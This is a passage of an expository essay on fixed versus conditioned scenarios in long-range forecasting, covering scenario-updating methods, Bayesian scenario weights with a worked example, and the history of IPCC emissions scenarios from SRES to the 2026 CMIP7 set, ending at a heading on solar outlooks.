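# Fixed and conditioned scenarios in long-range technology forecasting

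## What makes a scenario fixed or conditioned

A scenario is a coherent description, in words, numbers or both, of a possible future and the path that leads to it. Governments, companies and researchers write scenarios when they have to plan for a date so far off that a single forecast would be more precise than the evidence justifies. A scenario might describe the climate in 2100, Europe's electricity demand in 2040 or the abilities of AI systems in 2030. In the years between the writing of a scenario and the date it describes, new evidence arrives. A scenario is fixed if its authors leave it unchanged, and conditioned if they revise its starting point, rates of change or story to fit that evidence.

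If a scenario's text stays unchanged, a forecaster can compare answers from different people and different years, because everyone answered the same question, but the text may stop matching the facts. Revising the text repeatedly keeps it close to the facts, but the forecaster may write a passing trend into a description of the next twenty years. Climate modellers, energy agencies and AI forecasters all face this choice and have made it differently.

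### Scenarios, forecasts and projections

Climate research defines these terms most carefully, because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses the field, needs its many authors to use the same vocabulary. The IPCC's *Annex I Glossary* defines a scenario as a plausible description of how the future may develop, based on consistent assumptions about driving forces such as prices and technological change, and says that scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts. The IPCC's *Annex VII* defines a projection as a possible future course of some quantity, often the output of a model, that depends on assumptions that may or may not come true. According to the IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a projection becomes a forecast when someone labels it "most likely", so the same curve can be either one.

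A scenario can therefore be improbable and still be useful. OTexts' *Scenario forecasting*, part of an online forecasting textbook, treats this as the main difference from other kinds of expert judgement, which usually aim at a likely outcome. In practice, people use the term more loosely, including for predictive scenarios, which are very nearly forecasts told as stories. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a review of how computer scientists use the method, distinguishes predictive scenarios (what will happen?) from explorative ones (what can happen?) and normative ones, which concern futures that somebody wants to reach.

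Herman Kahn brought the word "scenario" into planning in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military. *Updating scenarios* (van den Berg, Scholten and colleagues, 2021) reports that Kahn saw a scenario as a set of hypothetical events that clarifies a chain of causes and the decision points along it. The oil company Shell made the method famous. *Polyscene* (2026) recounts how Shell's planners in the early 1970s wrote a family of scenarios, ranging from one in which producer states restricted the supply of oil to one in which there was no crisis and growth continued. Shell had not forecast the 1973 embargo, but its leaders had prepared for it by working through the disruption on paper. One company's experience in one crisis is weak evidence that the method works in general, but it shows that Kahn's successors wanted scenarios to help them prepare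 for events without having to forecast them.

### Two senses of "fixed"

In a controlled experiment, a scenario is fixed when every participant gets the same one. *What If TSF* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting models, has scenarios of this sort. Its designers hold the forecasting problem constant, vary only the scenario, and reuse the same alternatives across test cases, so that they can put a difference in the output down to the scenario. Psychologists do the same with people. *Forecasting* (2020), a long review of the field, describes an experiment on demand for mobile phones in which participants saw past data and a model's forecast, and then received an optimistic scenario, a pessimistic one, both, or none. (Scenarios helped accuracy only in some circumstances, the review concludes.)

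A scenario can also be fixed over time, meaning that its text stays the same from year to year. A scenario can be fixed in one of these senses without the other. A survey team might give all its respondents the same scenario in January and a completely rewritten one the following January. An analyst might keep a private scenario unchanged for a decade without showing it to anyone.

For example, Cristian deRitis (2023), an economist at Moody's Analytics, describes how lenders usually estimate future credit losses under three scenarios: a baseline at the 50th percentile, an upside at the 10th and a downside at the 90th. In any one quarter, auditors and shareholders see estimates based on the same three scenarios, but analysts redraw the scenarios each quarter. Unemployment in the downside scenario may peak at 8% in one quarter's version and at 10% in a version a few quarters later, even though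 both are set at the 90th percentile.

DeRitis contrasts this with an alternative he calls "fixed scenarios". The analyst writes a family of scenarios with unemployment peaks of, say, 4%, 6%, 8%, 10% and 15%, and never alters them. Only their probabilities change from quarter to quarter. The "8% unemployment" scenario always looks the same, which makes it easy to explain. But the analyst has to reconsider every probability at every update, and loses the new account economists write with each new downside scenario of how the economy would get there from its current state. DeRitis thinks this is a serious loss for a portfolio that is sensitive to the timing of a shock.

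His usage comes closest to the distinction between fixed and conditioned scenarios, but it is one economist's account of loan losses, and he calls the approach unconventional. The wider literature has not settled on names. *An updated scenario typology* (van Notten, Rotmans and colleagues, 2003) sorts about 70 scenario studies by 14 characteristics, including time scale, spatial scale and type of data. The paper notes that ongoing scenario processes were rare, which may be why the 14 do not include whether later evidence is allowed to change the scenario. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) compares more than 400 full and partial definitions of the word "scenario" alone. *Untangling scenario terminology* (Berggren and colleagues, 2025) finds the confusion at least as bad among practitioners as among researchers. "Fixed" and "conditioned" are therefore working labels. Calling a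 scenario fixed is also incomplete without saying for whom it stays the same, and until when.

### How analysts build each kind

Fixed and conditioned scenarios begin the same way. In the common "2×2" method, which van den Berg and colleagues summarise, analysts list the developments that could matter and rank them by importance and predictability. They pick two that are both important and hard to predict, and cross them to make a grid of four squares. For each square, they write a storyline about how the world arrives there, then add numbers for the starting value, rate of change and end value.

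To make a scenario fixed, forecasters stop revising it. They date the text, record the data behind the starting values, and give the same version to every modeller or respondent. If real values later differ from the starting values, they leave the error in place and note it. New evidence may change how probable they think the scenario is. If the scenario becomes useless, they retire it and issue a new one under a new name, as climate researchers do with their emissions scenarios.

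A conditioned scenario needs a procedure for revision as well. van den Berg and colleagues looked for one in the literature and found many statements that scenarios need updating and almost nothing on how to do it. They propose seven steps:

1. Define the boundary of the scenarios: region, period, focus and purpose.
2. Split the existing scenarios into layers and map how the layers depend on one another.
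3. Gather new information, both on assumptions already in the scenarios and on developments that the scenarios leave out.
4. Correct the numbers that have gone out of date.
5. Classify each new development by its impact and its uncertainty.
6. Change the layers that the classification points to, starting from the top.
7. Check that the scenarios are still plausible, consistent and different from one another.

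A team takes the first two steps once and repeats the rest at each update. The simplest form of step 4 is re-basing, in which the analyst resets the starting point to the latest observed data and leaves the rest of the path unchanged. Revising a rate of change is harder because the analyst must choose an estimation window, the stretch of past data used to calculate the trend. A short window gives more weight to a recent burst of growth.

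Every revision also makes it harder to see why a result changed. *Extended Scenario Bundle Analysis* (2026), a formal framework for scenario modelling, separates changes in the evidence from changes in the method applied to the same evidence. If an agency doubles its 2040 figure for some technology, the reason might be new sales data or a new team's preference for a different growth curve. The framework requires the analyst to attribute each change in the output to either evidence or method, and to attach a source, a date and a method to every updated entry. Without such a record, a reader may mistake a change in method for new evidence.

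### Updating one layer and leaving the others

Revision need not be all or nothing. van den Berg and colleagues divide a scenario into four layers, from the most general to the most detailed:

- The *framework* consists of the critical uncertainties on which the whole set rests, usually the two axes of the grid. A change here means writing new scenarios.
- The *storylines* tell in words how the world develops in each scenario.
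- The *industry-specific fundamentals* are the factors that drive the industry in question and the links between them, which analysts can draw as a flowchart.
- The *numbers* put values on those factors. If outside forecasts give electric vehicles 60% of the market in 2050, a scenario with strong pressure to cut carbon might use 75% and one with little pressure 40%.

Each layer of a scenario depends on the layers above it. If the storyline changes, the fundamentals and the numbers must change too, but an analyst can correct a number without changing the fundamentals or the storyline. A scenario can therefore have a conditioned bottom layer and a fixed top, and most published scenarios with yearly updates are probably mixed in this way.

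To decide how high in the four layers a development should reach, the analysts place it on a matrix of impact against uncertainty. A development with very high impact and very high uncertainty belongs in the framework. One with high impact and lower uncertainty, or medium impact and high uncertainty, belongs in the storylines. One with medium impact and low uncertainty belongs in the fundamentals, and one that is low on both is monitored at most. If a team corrects the same number in update after update, the storylines may leave out a trend that is under way, and the team should reconsider the higher layers. But van Vuuren and colleagues (2010), on whose work the scheme draws, argue that analysts should judge long-term assumptions by long-term trends, not short-term observations. The scheme does not specify how many corrections in a row indicate a long-term trend.

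The test case, electric vehicles, starts from three scenarios of the European power market to 2040. Base case follows current trends, Rocket puts decarbonisation first and meets the Paris climate targets, and Factory has little policy intervention and little interest in cutting carbon. The framework's two axes are the degree of decarbonisation and the level of policy intervention. Van den Berg and colleagues then found that several organisations kept revising their outlooks for electric vehicles from year to year, generally upward. Several experts they consulted rated the development as having low-to-medium uncertainty and medium-to-high impact, which put electric vehicles in the storylines.

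So all three storylines were revised, within the same framework, to include a faster and larger uptake of electric vehicles, by a different amount in each. In the fundamentals, more vehicles meant more demand for electricity and more generating capacity, from renewables in the green scenario and perhaps from fossil fuels in the others. The paper gives only illustrative numbers: renewable capacity might grow by 100% in Rocket and by 5% in Factory.

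This case is modest evidence. The team skipped step 4, the routine correction of existing numbers, and described the new storylines without writing them out. They judged the result by whether the process was clear and quick, and asked experts at Shell and in universities whether it would help them. One of the paper's four authors works at Shell. The team did not compare the updated scenarios with what later happened. The experts also disagreed about where to put electric vehicles on the matrix, and another panel might have assigned them to a different layer. The case does show that an update can rewrite the storylines without changing the axes.

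All three scenarios moved in the same direction in response to faster uptake of electric vehicles, although this evidence seems to make Rocket more likely and Factory less likely. The scenario school to which the 2×2 method belongs treats all scenarios in a set as equally plausible and gives them no probabilities, so new evidence can change only their text. Over time, such changes may make the scenarios too similar, and step 7 includes a check for whether any two have moved "too close".

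### Conditional forecasts and scenario weights

A set with probabilities gives the evidence somewhere else to go. Two different probabilities are involved, and their names invite confusion.

A conditional forecast estimates how likely an outcome is if a given scenario happens. For example, an economist might estimate warming if emissions follow a set path, or an expert might estimate unemployment if AI progress is fast. *Taking the Highway or the Green Road?* (2025) describes how climate researchers usually fix a driver, such as carbon dioxide emissions or energy use, at a chosen level and see what the model gives. The paper proposes letting the driver vary within limits, because nobody knows how far the world will cut emissions. Either way, the forecast does not predict whether the scenario will happen. An expert can give an excellent conditional forecast for a scenario that never happens,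 but nobody will be able to check it directly.

A scenario weight is the probability of a scenario given the evidence, which a conditional forecast leaves out. A detailed story has almost no chance of coming true in every detail, so it makes sense to read a weight as the probability that the world will resemble this scenario more than the others in the set. To get an ordinary forecast, which assumes no single scenario, the analyst multiplies the probability of the outcome under each scenario by that scenario's weight and adds the products. In a conditioned scenario, by contrast, the analyst has changed the description itself.

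Researchers disagree about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. Opponents worry that readers will look only at the most probable scenario, which defeats the purpose of having several. Rebonato, Melin and Zhang, in *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios*, reply that without probabilities scenarios are of limited use to anyone who has to weigh a risk against its cost. For example, an investor cannot price the risk of a flood described only as "plausible". Probabilities can be added without changing the scenarios themselves. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios from probabilistic IAM simulations*, for instance, derives likelihoods for existing climate scenarios by comparing the emissions they imply with those in a large number of model runs.

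Bayes' rule says how weights should respond to evidence. Let *w* be the weight of a scenario before the evidence and *L* its likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that scenario is true. For a set of *n* scenarios, the new weight of scenario *i* is

*w*ᵢ(new) = *w*ᵢ*L*ᵢ / (*w*₁*L*₁ + *w*₂*L*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*L*ₙ)

The division only makes the weights add up to 100% again. The formula doesn't change the content of the scenarios. *Evidence with Uncertain Likelihoods* (2014) calls this the standard way to update a probability on an observation, but points out that it needs a joint probability distribution over hypotheses and observations. The forecaster therefore has to give every scenario a starting weight and define it precisely enough to work out how probable each observation would be under it. For example, a forecaster can't calculate a likelihood for a storyline about "rapid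 progress" without specifying a rate.

### A worked example

Take an invented quantity that grows by doubling, and three fixed scenarios for it, with doubling times of 4, 7 and 12 months. The forecaster starts with weights of 20%, 50% and 30%. After a year the scenarios predict 3, 1.71 and 1 doublings. Measurement gives 2.4 doublings, with a standard error of 0.7. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the likelihood of each scenario is proportional to

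exp(−(measured − predicted)² / (2 × 0.7²))

The right half of the table shows the same exercise after only three months, with growth at the same pace (0.6 doublings) and the same standard error.

| Doubling time | Starting weight | Predicted, 12 months | Relative likelihood | New weight | Predicted, 3 months | Relative likelihood | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 20% | 3.00 | 0.69 | 28% | 0.75 | 0.98 | 21% |
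| 7 months | 50% | 1.71 | 0.62 | 63% | 0.43 | 0.97 | 51% |
| 12 months | 30% | 1.00 | 0.14 | 8% | 0.25 | 0.88 | 28% |

A year of data cuts the slow scenario's weight from 30% to 8%. (The new weights add up to 99% because of rounding.) The measurement is slightly closer to the 4-month scenario than to the 7-month one, but the 7-month scenario keeps the largest weight because it started with much more. The combined forecast for the following year rises from 1.76 doublings to 2.02, while the three scenarios themselves stay the same.

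Three months of data barely distinguish the scenarios, because the fastest and slowest are then only half a doubling apart, which is less than one standard error. At this level of measurement error, the predictions of the 4-month and 7-month scenarios take about 13 months to differ by two standard errors, and those of the 7-month and 12-month scenarios take almost two years.

Suppose a forecaster keeps a single conditioned scenario and resets its rate to match the latest data. A record of 2.4 doublings in a year implies a doubling time of 5 months, and so does a record of 0.6 doublings in three months. The forecaster would adopt the same scenario with the same confidence in both cases, even though the shorter record is also compatible with no growth. A careful forecaster could add a rule that gives short records less weight, but Bayes' rule does this automatically.

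Engineers use the same arithmetic on a much larger scale for tsunami warnings. *On the performance of sequential Bayesian update* (Nomura, Hirao Vermare and colleagues, 2024) used 1,771 simulated tsunamis for Westport, a coastal city in Washington state. Simulations are too slow to run during an emergency, so the scenarios must be prepared beforehand, and only their weights change as wave-gauge data arrive. In each round of the test, the researchers set aside a fifth of the simulations as stand-ins for real events and updated the weights of the rest. Predictions of wave height were worst with one minute of data, and data beyond the first three or four minutes improved them little.

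That study also had a weakness common to every fixed set, which is that even the best match may look little like the event when the scenarios differ greatly from one another. Nomura and colleagues tried to fix this by blending all the scenarios in proportion to their weights. The blend was slightly better at showing which ground would flood, no better for wave height, and worse for maximum flood depth. These mock events came from the same simulations as the scenarios, unlike a real earthquake.

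Suppose the quantity in the invented example had doubled six times in the year. Bayes' rule would give the 4-month scenario more than 99.9% of the weight, although it predicted three doublings and missed by over four standard errors. The weights show which scenario in the set fits best, and they add up to 100% even when none fits. To notice a poor fit, a forecaster has to check the size of the miss as well as the weights, and then has to write a new scenario.

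The calculation also assumes that one doubling time held for the whole year. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2012) stresses this condition for updating by likelihood in general, using the example of a coin. If somebody may swap the coin for one with a different bias before each toss, past tosses no longer bear on the next one in the way the method assumes. A trend break, meaning a lasting change in the process behind a trend, violates the condition in the same way. If growth had a 12-month doubling time in the first half of the year and a 4-month doubling time in the second, the year's total would be two doublings, and the weights would favour the 7-month scenario even though it was not true in either half.

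## Climate emissions scenarios, held fixed for years and then replaced

Climate researchers have worked with fixed scenarios since 1990, long enough to compare the older ones with what happened. The IPCC and the modelling groups behind its reports issue a set of emissions scenarios, leave it unchanged for years while other researchers build on it, and then replace the whole set. Since 1990, critics have said the scenarios assume too much growth in emissions, then too little, then too much again.

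### Why every model runs the same emissions

A scenario passes through several teams before anyone can estimate its effects on harvests or coastlines. The first teams use integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, energy and land use together, to turn a storyline into emissions for each year to 2100. Other specialists adjust those emissions to a new baseline. Climate modelling centres then run them through Earth system models, which simulate the atmosphere, oceans, ice and carbon cycle. Impact researchers use the resulting temperatures and rainfall to estimate the damage. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) coordinates the modelling centres in numbered rounds.

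If one centre's model projects 3°C of warming by 2100 and another's projects 4°C from the same emissions, the difference comes from how the models represent the climate, apart from some natural variability. A CMIP scenario therefore has to be the same for all participants.

Each set of scenarios then stays fixed for years, mostly because Earth system models take so much computing that centres can run only a handful of scenarios in each round. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, describe the effect on the sixth round, CMIP6, which took from 2015, when the integrated assessment teams produced their emissions scenarios, to 2020, when the last climate runs finished. By then the first five projected years had already passed, and many impact researchers were only starting their work.

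### The sets and where they join the data

Each new set of scenarios begins in the year its historical data end. The table gives that year for the sets used since the early 1990s.

| Set | Joins observed data at | CMIP round | IPCC assessment reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| IS92 | 1990 | none | Second |
| SRES | 2000 | CMIP3 | Third and Fourth |
| RCPs | 2005 | CMIP5 | Fifth |
| SSPs | 2014 or 2015 | CMIP6 | Sixth |
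| CMIP7 scenarios | 2023 | CMIP7 | Seventh, due 2028 or 2029 |

IS92 takes its name from the year of publication. The *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES), which the IPCC published in 2000, defines four families of scenarios, A1, A2, B1 and B2, by crossing two axes. One axis runs from globalisation to regional self-reliance and the other from economic to environmental priorities. Six modelling teams quantified the families, producing 40 scenarios. None includes climate policy, because the report was meant to show what would happen without it.

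Climate researchers reversed the usual order of work to save time when they developed the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs). They began with four paths for greenhouse gas concentrations, chosen to span the published literature, and left the social and economic stories for later. The number in each path's name, the highest being RCP8.5, gives its radiative forcing in 2100, which is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that the added gases trap. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) supplied the stories some years later, and a label such as SSP5-8.5 identifies both the story and the forcing.

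Re-basing requires some judgment, because scientists disagree even about past emissions. The SRES teams started from different figures for 1990, so the writers averaged them and gave every scenario the same values for 1990 and 2000. The values for 2000 were estimates, since most of the models used data from 1990 and 1995 and the teams had done most of their calculations well before 1999.

### Checking SRES against the 1990s

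By 2003 critics were saying that SRES assumed too much economic growth and that its projected emissions already differed from actual emissions. Van Vuuren and O'Neill (2006), in *The consistency of IPCC's SRES scenarios to recent literature and recent projections*, tested these claims by comparing the scenarios with newer data for 1990–2000 and with newer projections. The world totals for the decade were as follows.

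| Change, 1990–2000 | SRES | Later data |
|---|---|---|
| Population | +16% to +17% | +15% |
| Income per person | +7% to +17% | +13% |
| Primary energy use | +11% to +16% | +15% |
| Carbon dioxide from energy and industry | +15% | +8% to +13% |
| Methane | +7% | +1% |
| Sulphur dioxide | −3% | −17% to −21% |

Most of these differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the data. Estimates of methane emissions, for instance, could be wrong by 23% in either direction. The carbon dioxide gap came largely from China. The SRES teams had expected China's emissions to keep growing fast through the late 1990s, but some inventories showed them falling as the economy slowed and the government closed small coal mines. Statisticians later revised China's coal use for those years upward, which closed part of the gap even though the scenarios hadn't changed.

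The worst error in the SRES scenarios was clearly their overestimate of sulphur dioxide emissions. Sulphur dioxide cools the climate, so a scenario with too much of it underestimates warming over the next few decades. During the review of SRES, critics had complained that some of its sulphur scenarios were too low. Revising the numbers to satisfy experts at the time would have increased the error.

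Given this evidence, Van Vuuren and O'Neill saw no need for a large-scale update of the scenarios. The mismatches were small at the global level, and nothing had refuted the ideas behind the storylines. A stable set also let the IPCC compare studies of climate, impacts and policy based on the same assumptions. They admitted that there are no hard criteria for when a scenario has become outdated, so their conclusion was a judgement based on ten years of a 110-year scenario.

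Their answer also depended on who was using the scenarios. A climate modeller looking a century ahead loses little if emissions in 2010 are slightly off, but has to do a lot of extra work for every new set of scenarios. An economist estimating the cost of cutting emissions needs the first two or three decades to be right, because much of the cost comes in those decades. Van Vuuren and O'Neill therefore suggested that individual teams update their own versions while keeping the SRES storylines and shared criteria. Of a scenario's four layers, they wanted to condition the numbers and leave the upper layers fixed. They thought such updates would generally stay comparable with earlier work.

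### The emissions boom after 2000

The SRES scenarios had overestimated emissions growth, but after 2000 most of them were well below the actual rate. They projected growth of between 1.4% and 3.4% a year for 2000–2010. Van Vuuren and Riahi (2008), in *Do recent emission trends imply higher emissions forever?*, put global growth since 2000 at more than 3% a year, and China's energy emissions grew by more than 10% a year. The scenarios had also assumed that the world would emit less carbon for each unit of economic output. This ratio instead rose by 0.37% a year in that decade, while even the closest scenario had it falling by 0.1% a year.

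Raupach and colleagues, and separately Sheehan, suggested that the long decline in the energy and carbon needed per unit of output had reversed. If they were right, every impact study based on SRES was too optimistic.

Whether emissions had exceeded the scenarios depended on which scenarios they were compared with. Le Quéré, Raupach and Canadell (2010), in *Recent trends in CO2 emissions*, explained that their earlier papers had compared real emissions with the average of each family of scenarios, and real emissions were above every average. Other researchers thought the comparison was with the six individual scenarios that climate modellers used, one of which was higher than real emissions. Some went on to claim that the IPCC was underestimating future warming, which Le Quéré and her co-authors said their results did not support. Emissions grew by 3% a year in 2000–2009, faster than in 35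 of the full set of 40 scenarios, or 34 if growth is measured from the end points of the decade.

The choice mattered because a single scenario carries the quirks of the model behind it. Over 2000–2010, the A1 scenario with a balanced energy mix had higher emissions than the A1 scenario devoted to fossil fuels, which makes no sense given the storylines and reflects one model's bias. Averaging across models removes that bias. Martin Manning and colleagues objected that an average is not a coherent scenario, since each model makes its own linked choices about land, energy and other gases. The average is probably better for checking one gas over one decade, but a climate model needs inputs that are consistent with each other.

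### Do a few years of data say anything about a century?

Van Vuuren, Edmonds, Smith and others answered the critics in 2010. They argued that different forces drive emissions over a few years and over several decades. A recession or a construction boom can change growth this year, but over fifty years the replacement of power stations, the development of technology and the depletion of resources matter more, and long-term models represent little besides these slow processes. They also examined the long historical record of emissions and found that short-term observations had been very poor indicators of long-term developments. They therefore argued that long-term scenarios should be judged only by long-term trends, and asked for shared data sets and protocols for doing so.

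A simple version of the same test is possible with later data. The table shows how fast global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry grew in successive periods, and the result of extending each rate for fifty years.

| Estimation window | Growth per year | Emissions after 50 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–1998 | 0.6% | 1.3 times the starting level |
| 1999–2012 | 2.6% | 3.6 times |
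| 2013–2018 | 0.8% | 1.5 times |
| 1990–2018 | 1.7% | 2.3 times |

A forecaster who re-estimated the trend at the end of each period would have nearly tripled the fifty-year projection and then cut it by more than half. The boom lasted some thirteen years, which most people would consider a long record. Emissions rose from 6.2 to about 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year between 1990 and 2018. That growth is near the middle of the range in each set of scenarios, so the defenders of the fixed scenarios were right about growth rates in this episode.

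Richard Richels, Richard Tol and Gary Yohe had argued the opposite in a 2008 letter to *Nature*, calling for continual adjustment of emissions scenarios. The case for adjustment is stronger than the table suggests. Waiting for long-term evidence can keep a bad scenario in use for decades, and the 2010 argument included no length of time after which repeated misses should count against a scenario. A government that sets a carbon price this year also needs a scenario that starts from this year's emissions, because with a ten-year-old one it will misjudge how far it has to cut.

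Le Quéré and her co-authors also gave a physical reason for taking the boom seriously. A coal-fired power station runs for decades, so a burst of building commits the world to emissions long after it ends. Later data support part of this. Growth slowed after 2012, but emissions didn't return to the path they would have followed without the boom. After thirteen years of growth at 2.6%, instead of the 1% that might have been expected, emissions are about 23% higher, and slower growth afterwards doesn't remove the difference.

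The boom had a lasting effect on the level of emissions but only a temporary effect on their growth rate. A team that re-based its scenarios in 2012, resetting the starting point but leaving the long-term rates alone, would have accounted for the change in level without treating the faster growth as permanent. It would have forecast emissions more accurately than a team that changed nothing, and much more accurately than one that extended the 2.6% growth rate. Nobody could be sure of this in 2012. If coal-led growth had spread from China to India and Africa at the same pace, extending the trend would have been the most accurate choice.

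### RCP8.5 and a match for the wrong reasons

The boom may also help to explain why researchers who used the scenarios soon began calling RCP8.5 "business as usual". Its developers had described it as a high case without climate policy, near the 90th percentile of the emissions scenarios published at the time. Someone asked for a best guess between 2007 and 2013 could reasonably have picked RCP8.5, because emissions were rising about as fast as in that scenario. The scenario's text never changed, but its readers had in effect given it much more weight than its developers intended. A passing trend can therefore affect an analysis through the weight readers give a scenario, even when the text is fixed.

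In 2020 Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 by comparing it with the total carbon dioxide that humanity had emitted since 2005. The two agreed to within 1%. They also argued that RCP8.5 was the best match for emissions up to the middle of the century under current and stated policies.

Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters replied that RCP8.5 had matched total carbon dioxide emissions only because two errors cancelled. It overestimated emissions from fossil fuels, the main human source, and underestimated those from changes in land use such as clearing forests. Hausfather and Peters thought this made the scenario a poor guide to the future, since its later emissions come overwhelmingly from growth in fossil fuels, whose emissions it already overestimated.

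Schwalm and his colleagues answered that the climate responds to total carbon dioxide emissions, whatever their source. A tonne of carbon dioxide from a burning forest warms the planet as much as a tonne from a power station, so a scenario with the right total is a sound basis for judging climate risk in the coming decades.

A climate model given the right total emissions will simulate the years already observed correctly, even if the components of that total are wrong. Its projections can still be wrong, because the components grow at different rates. In an invented example, a scenario starts with 11 units of fossil emissions growing at 3% a year and a constant 0.5 units from land, while actual emissions start with 10 fossil units growing at 1% a year and a constant 1.5 from land. Both total 11.5 units at the start, but after thirty years the scenario reaches 27.2 and actual emissions reach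 15.0. An analyst who checked the two components separately would have seen the mismatch in the first year.

The match to within 1% also did little to single out RCP8.5, because cumulative emissions from 2005 to 2020 were close to several other scenarios too, including the medium-high IS92a and SSP3-7.0. These scenarios lead to quite different amounts of warming by 2100. Under Bayes' rule, the observation should barely have changed the relative weights of the medium-high scenarios and the highest one, because it was nearly as likely under each. A scenario can fit past emissions for the wrong reasons, and even one that fits for the right reasons is unlikely to be distinguishable from the others after only fifteen years.

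### The 2026 replacement

Van Vuuren, O'Neill and their co-authors published the design of the next set of scenarios in April 2026, for use in CMIP7 and the IPCC's Seventh Assessment Report. They judge that the emissions in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, have become implausible because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and the recent trend in emissions.

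They also revised the bottom of the range, which attracted far less public attention. Many of the low scenarios in CMIP6 required emissions to fall during the 2020s, but emissions kept rising. The authors now think that some overshoot of 1.5°C, the lower of the Paris Agreement's two temperature limits, is unavoidable. The new range is therefore narrower than the old one at both ends, as one would expect when part of the century has passed and its emissions are known.

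There are seven new scenarios:

- *High* follows a world that weakens or abandons climate policy.
- *High-to-Low* follows nearly the same path until mid-century and then cuts carbon dioxide to net zero by 2100.
- *Medium* extends the policies in force in 2025, without counting pledges that no policy yet supports.
- *Medium-to-Low* adds stronger policy after a delay.
- *Low* is likely to keep warming below 2°C.
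- *Very Low* keeps peak warming as close to 1.5°C as is still plausible.
- *Low-to-Negative* overshoots further and then removes large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air.

To re-base the scenarios, the teams set them all to the same observed emissions for 2023, the latest year with data for all the gases they needed. Each model had to stay close to current trends for 2024 and 2025, and the scenarios follow their storylines from 2026. The new starting point reflects the Covid-19 pandemic and recent changes in natural gas use, neither of which CMIP6 could include. Van Vuuren and colleagues expect the scenarios to stay within a fairly narrow band until 2030. Even so, the data will be five or six years old when the IPCC's report appears.

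The designers assigned no probabilities to the scenarios. Researchers have produced probabilistic projections of emissions, but these depend on methods and judgements that the wider community does not share. The designers required only that each scenario be plausible, meaning that its likelihood is not negligible, and they call this a subjective judgement. They told the modelling teams to make High "as high as plausible" and Very Low "as low as plausible". They expect both to be less likely than the scenarios in between, but do not say by how much.

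The High scenario describes a world of resurgent nationalism and regional conflict in which governments give up on climate cooperation and the cost of renewable energy stops falling. Its developers stress that this would be a deep departure from current trends, not "business as usual". In their preliminary figures, annual emissions at the top of the range end the century about a third above today's, and warming reaches almost 3.5°C above the level of 1850–1900. *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026), published a month later by the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt, shows High reaching a forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre around 2120, about 20 years after RCP8.5 does. Schmidt describes the comparison as approximate and open to revision. On these numbers, the highest scenario has moved down much less than the word "implausible" might suggest.

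In earlier rounds of CMIP, most models received a fixed concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, but most CMIP7 runs will fix emissions instead and let each model calculate how much the oceans and forests absorb. The range of results will be wider because it will include uncertainty about the carbon cycle as well as the response to warming. To separate these two sources of uncertainty, CMIP7's designers ask the same centres to repeat at least the Medium scenario with fixed concentrations.

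The designers of the CMIP7 scenarios did not try to match them to the CMIP6 ones. CMIP6 had been explicitly meant to allow comparison with CMIP5, and some researchers used that comparison to work out how much of the change in projected warming came from new models and how much from new scenarios. For CMIP7, the designers prefer to measure progress in the models with a separate set of standard experiments that modelling centres run in every round. These experiments don't describe plausible futures, so they don't go out of date. A field can therefore use fixed experiments to compare models over time and update its scenarios as the evidence changes, instead of relying on one set of scenarios for both purposes.

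### Was the correction too slow?

Researchers were questioning in print whether RCP8.5 was plausible by 2017, and it was replaced in 2026. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, has argued for years that the field was too slow to correct itself and kept using an extreme scenario as a baseline. He traces the scenario's flaw to one assumption, a large-scale return to coal, and says that a scenario requiring five times the world's proven coal reserves was never plausible.

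The CMIP7 designers say that the scenario *became* implausible, which would mean that events overtook a reasonable scenario and that the remedy is to replace scenarios more often. Pielke says it was flawed from the beginning, in which case somebody could have found the flaw by examining its inputs, without waiting for new emissions data. Both accounts can be partly true. Pielke also extends his criticism to all the RCPs and SSPs, though a reader who followed up his references found support only for the high scenario. In the new High scenario, the world still burns considerably more fossil fuel than its known reserves, meaning deposits that companies can extract at current prices and with current technology. The amount burned stays well below estimates of total resources, which include deposits that are undiscovered or too expensive to extract today.

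Schmidt considers the replacement routine, since modellers issue new scenarios for each round, as everyone in the field expected. He rejects the idea that it is an admission of fault. He also defends high scenarios on scientific grounds. Strong forcing makes a system's response easier to distinguish from natural variability. The last IPCC report averaged the models' results at 3°C and 4°C of warming, and only the SSP5-8.5 runs included enough models that reached those levels. Similar damage could also follow from lower emissions if the climate is more sensitive, or the carbon cycle weaker, than in most models. Pielke, replying beneath Schmidt's post, agreed that extreme scenarios have many legitimate uses. They still disagree, mostly about how often researchers mistook such scenarios for forecasts and who should have stopped them.

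One of Schmidt's examples is weaker than the rest. Models of the Greenland ice sheet run with RCP8.5 produced less melting than scientists had already observed. He suggests that when a model is not sensitive enough, an exaggerated scenario may give the more likely answer. This again relies on two errors cancelling, this time on purpose. It could work if someone knew the size of both errors, but then correcting the ice model would be safer.

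Schmidt concedes that the process is too slow. Banks and consultants have treated CMIP6 scenarios as predictions, and adaptation planners have often assumed that one pathway was the most likely. These mistakes do more damage when a pathway takes a decade to update. He thinks annual updates are possible if funders prioritize them.

Updating the emissions data every year would take fairly little effort, and re-basing alone would have captured the lasting part of the post-2000 boom. Running every update through the full Earth system models would take far more effort, and impact researchers would have to compare results from a different set each year. Emulators, which are fast statistical imitations of the large models, might eventually do much of that work. According to Van Vuuren and colleagues, no emulator can yet supply everything that impact researchers need, such as daily weather, and emulators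 are least reliable for futures in which temperatures peak and then fall. Four of the seven new scenarios are designed to explore roughly that kind of future.

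## Solar power outlooks, revised yearly and still too low

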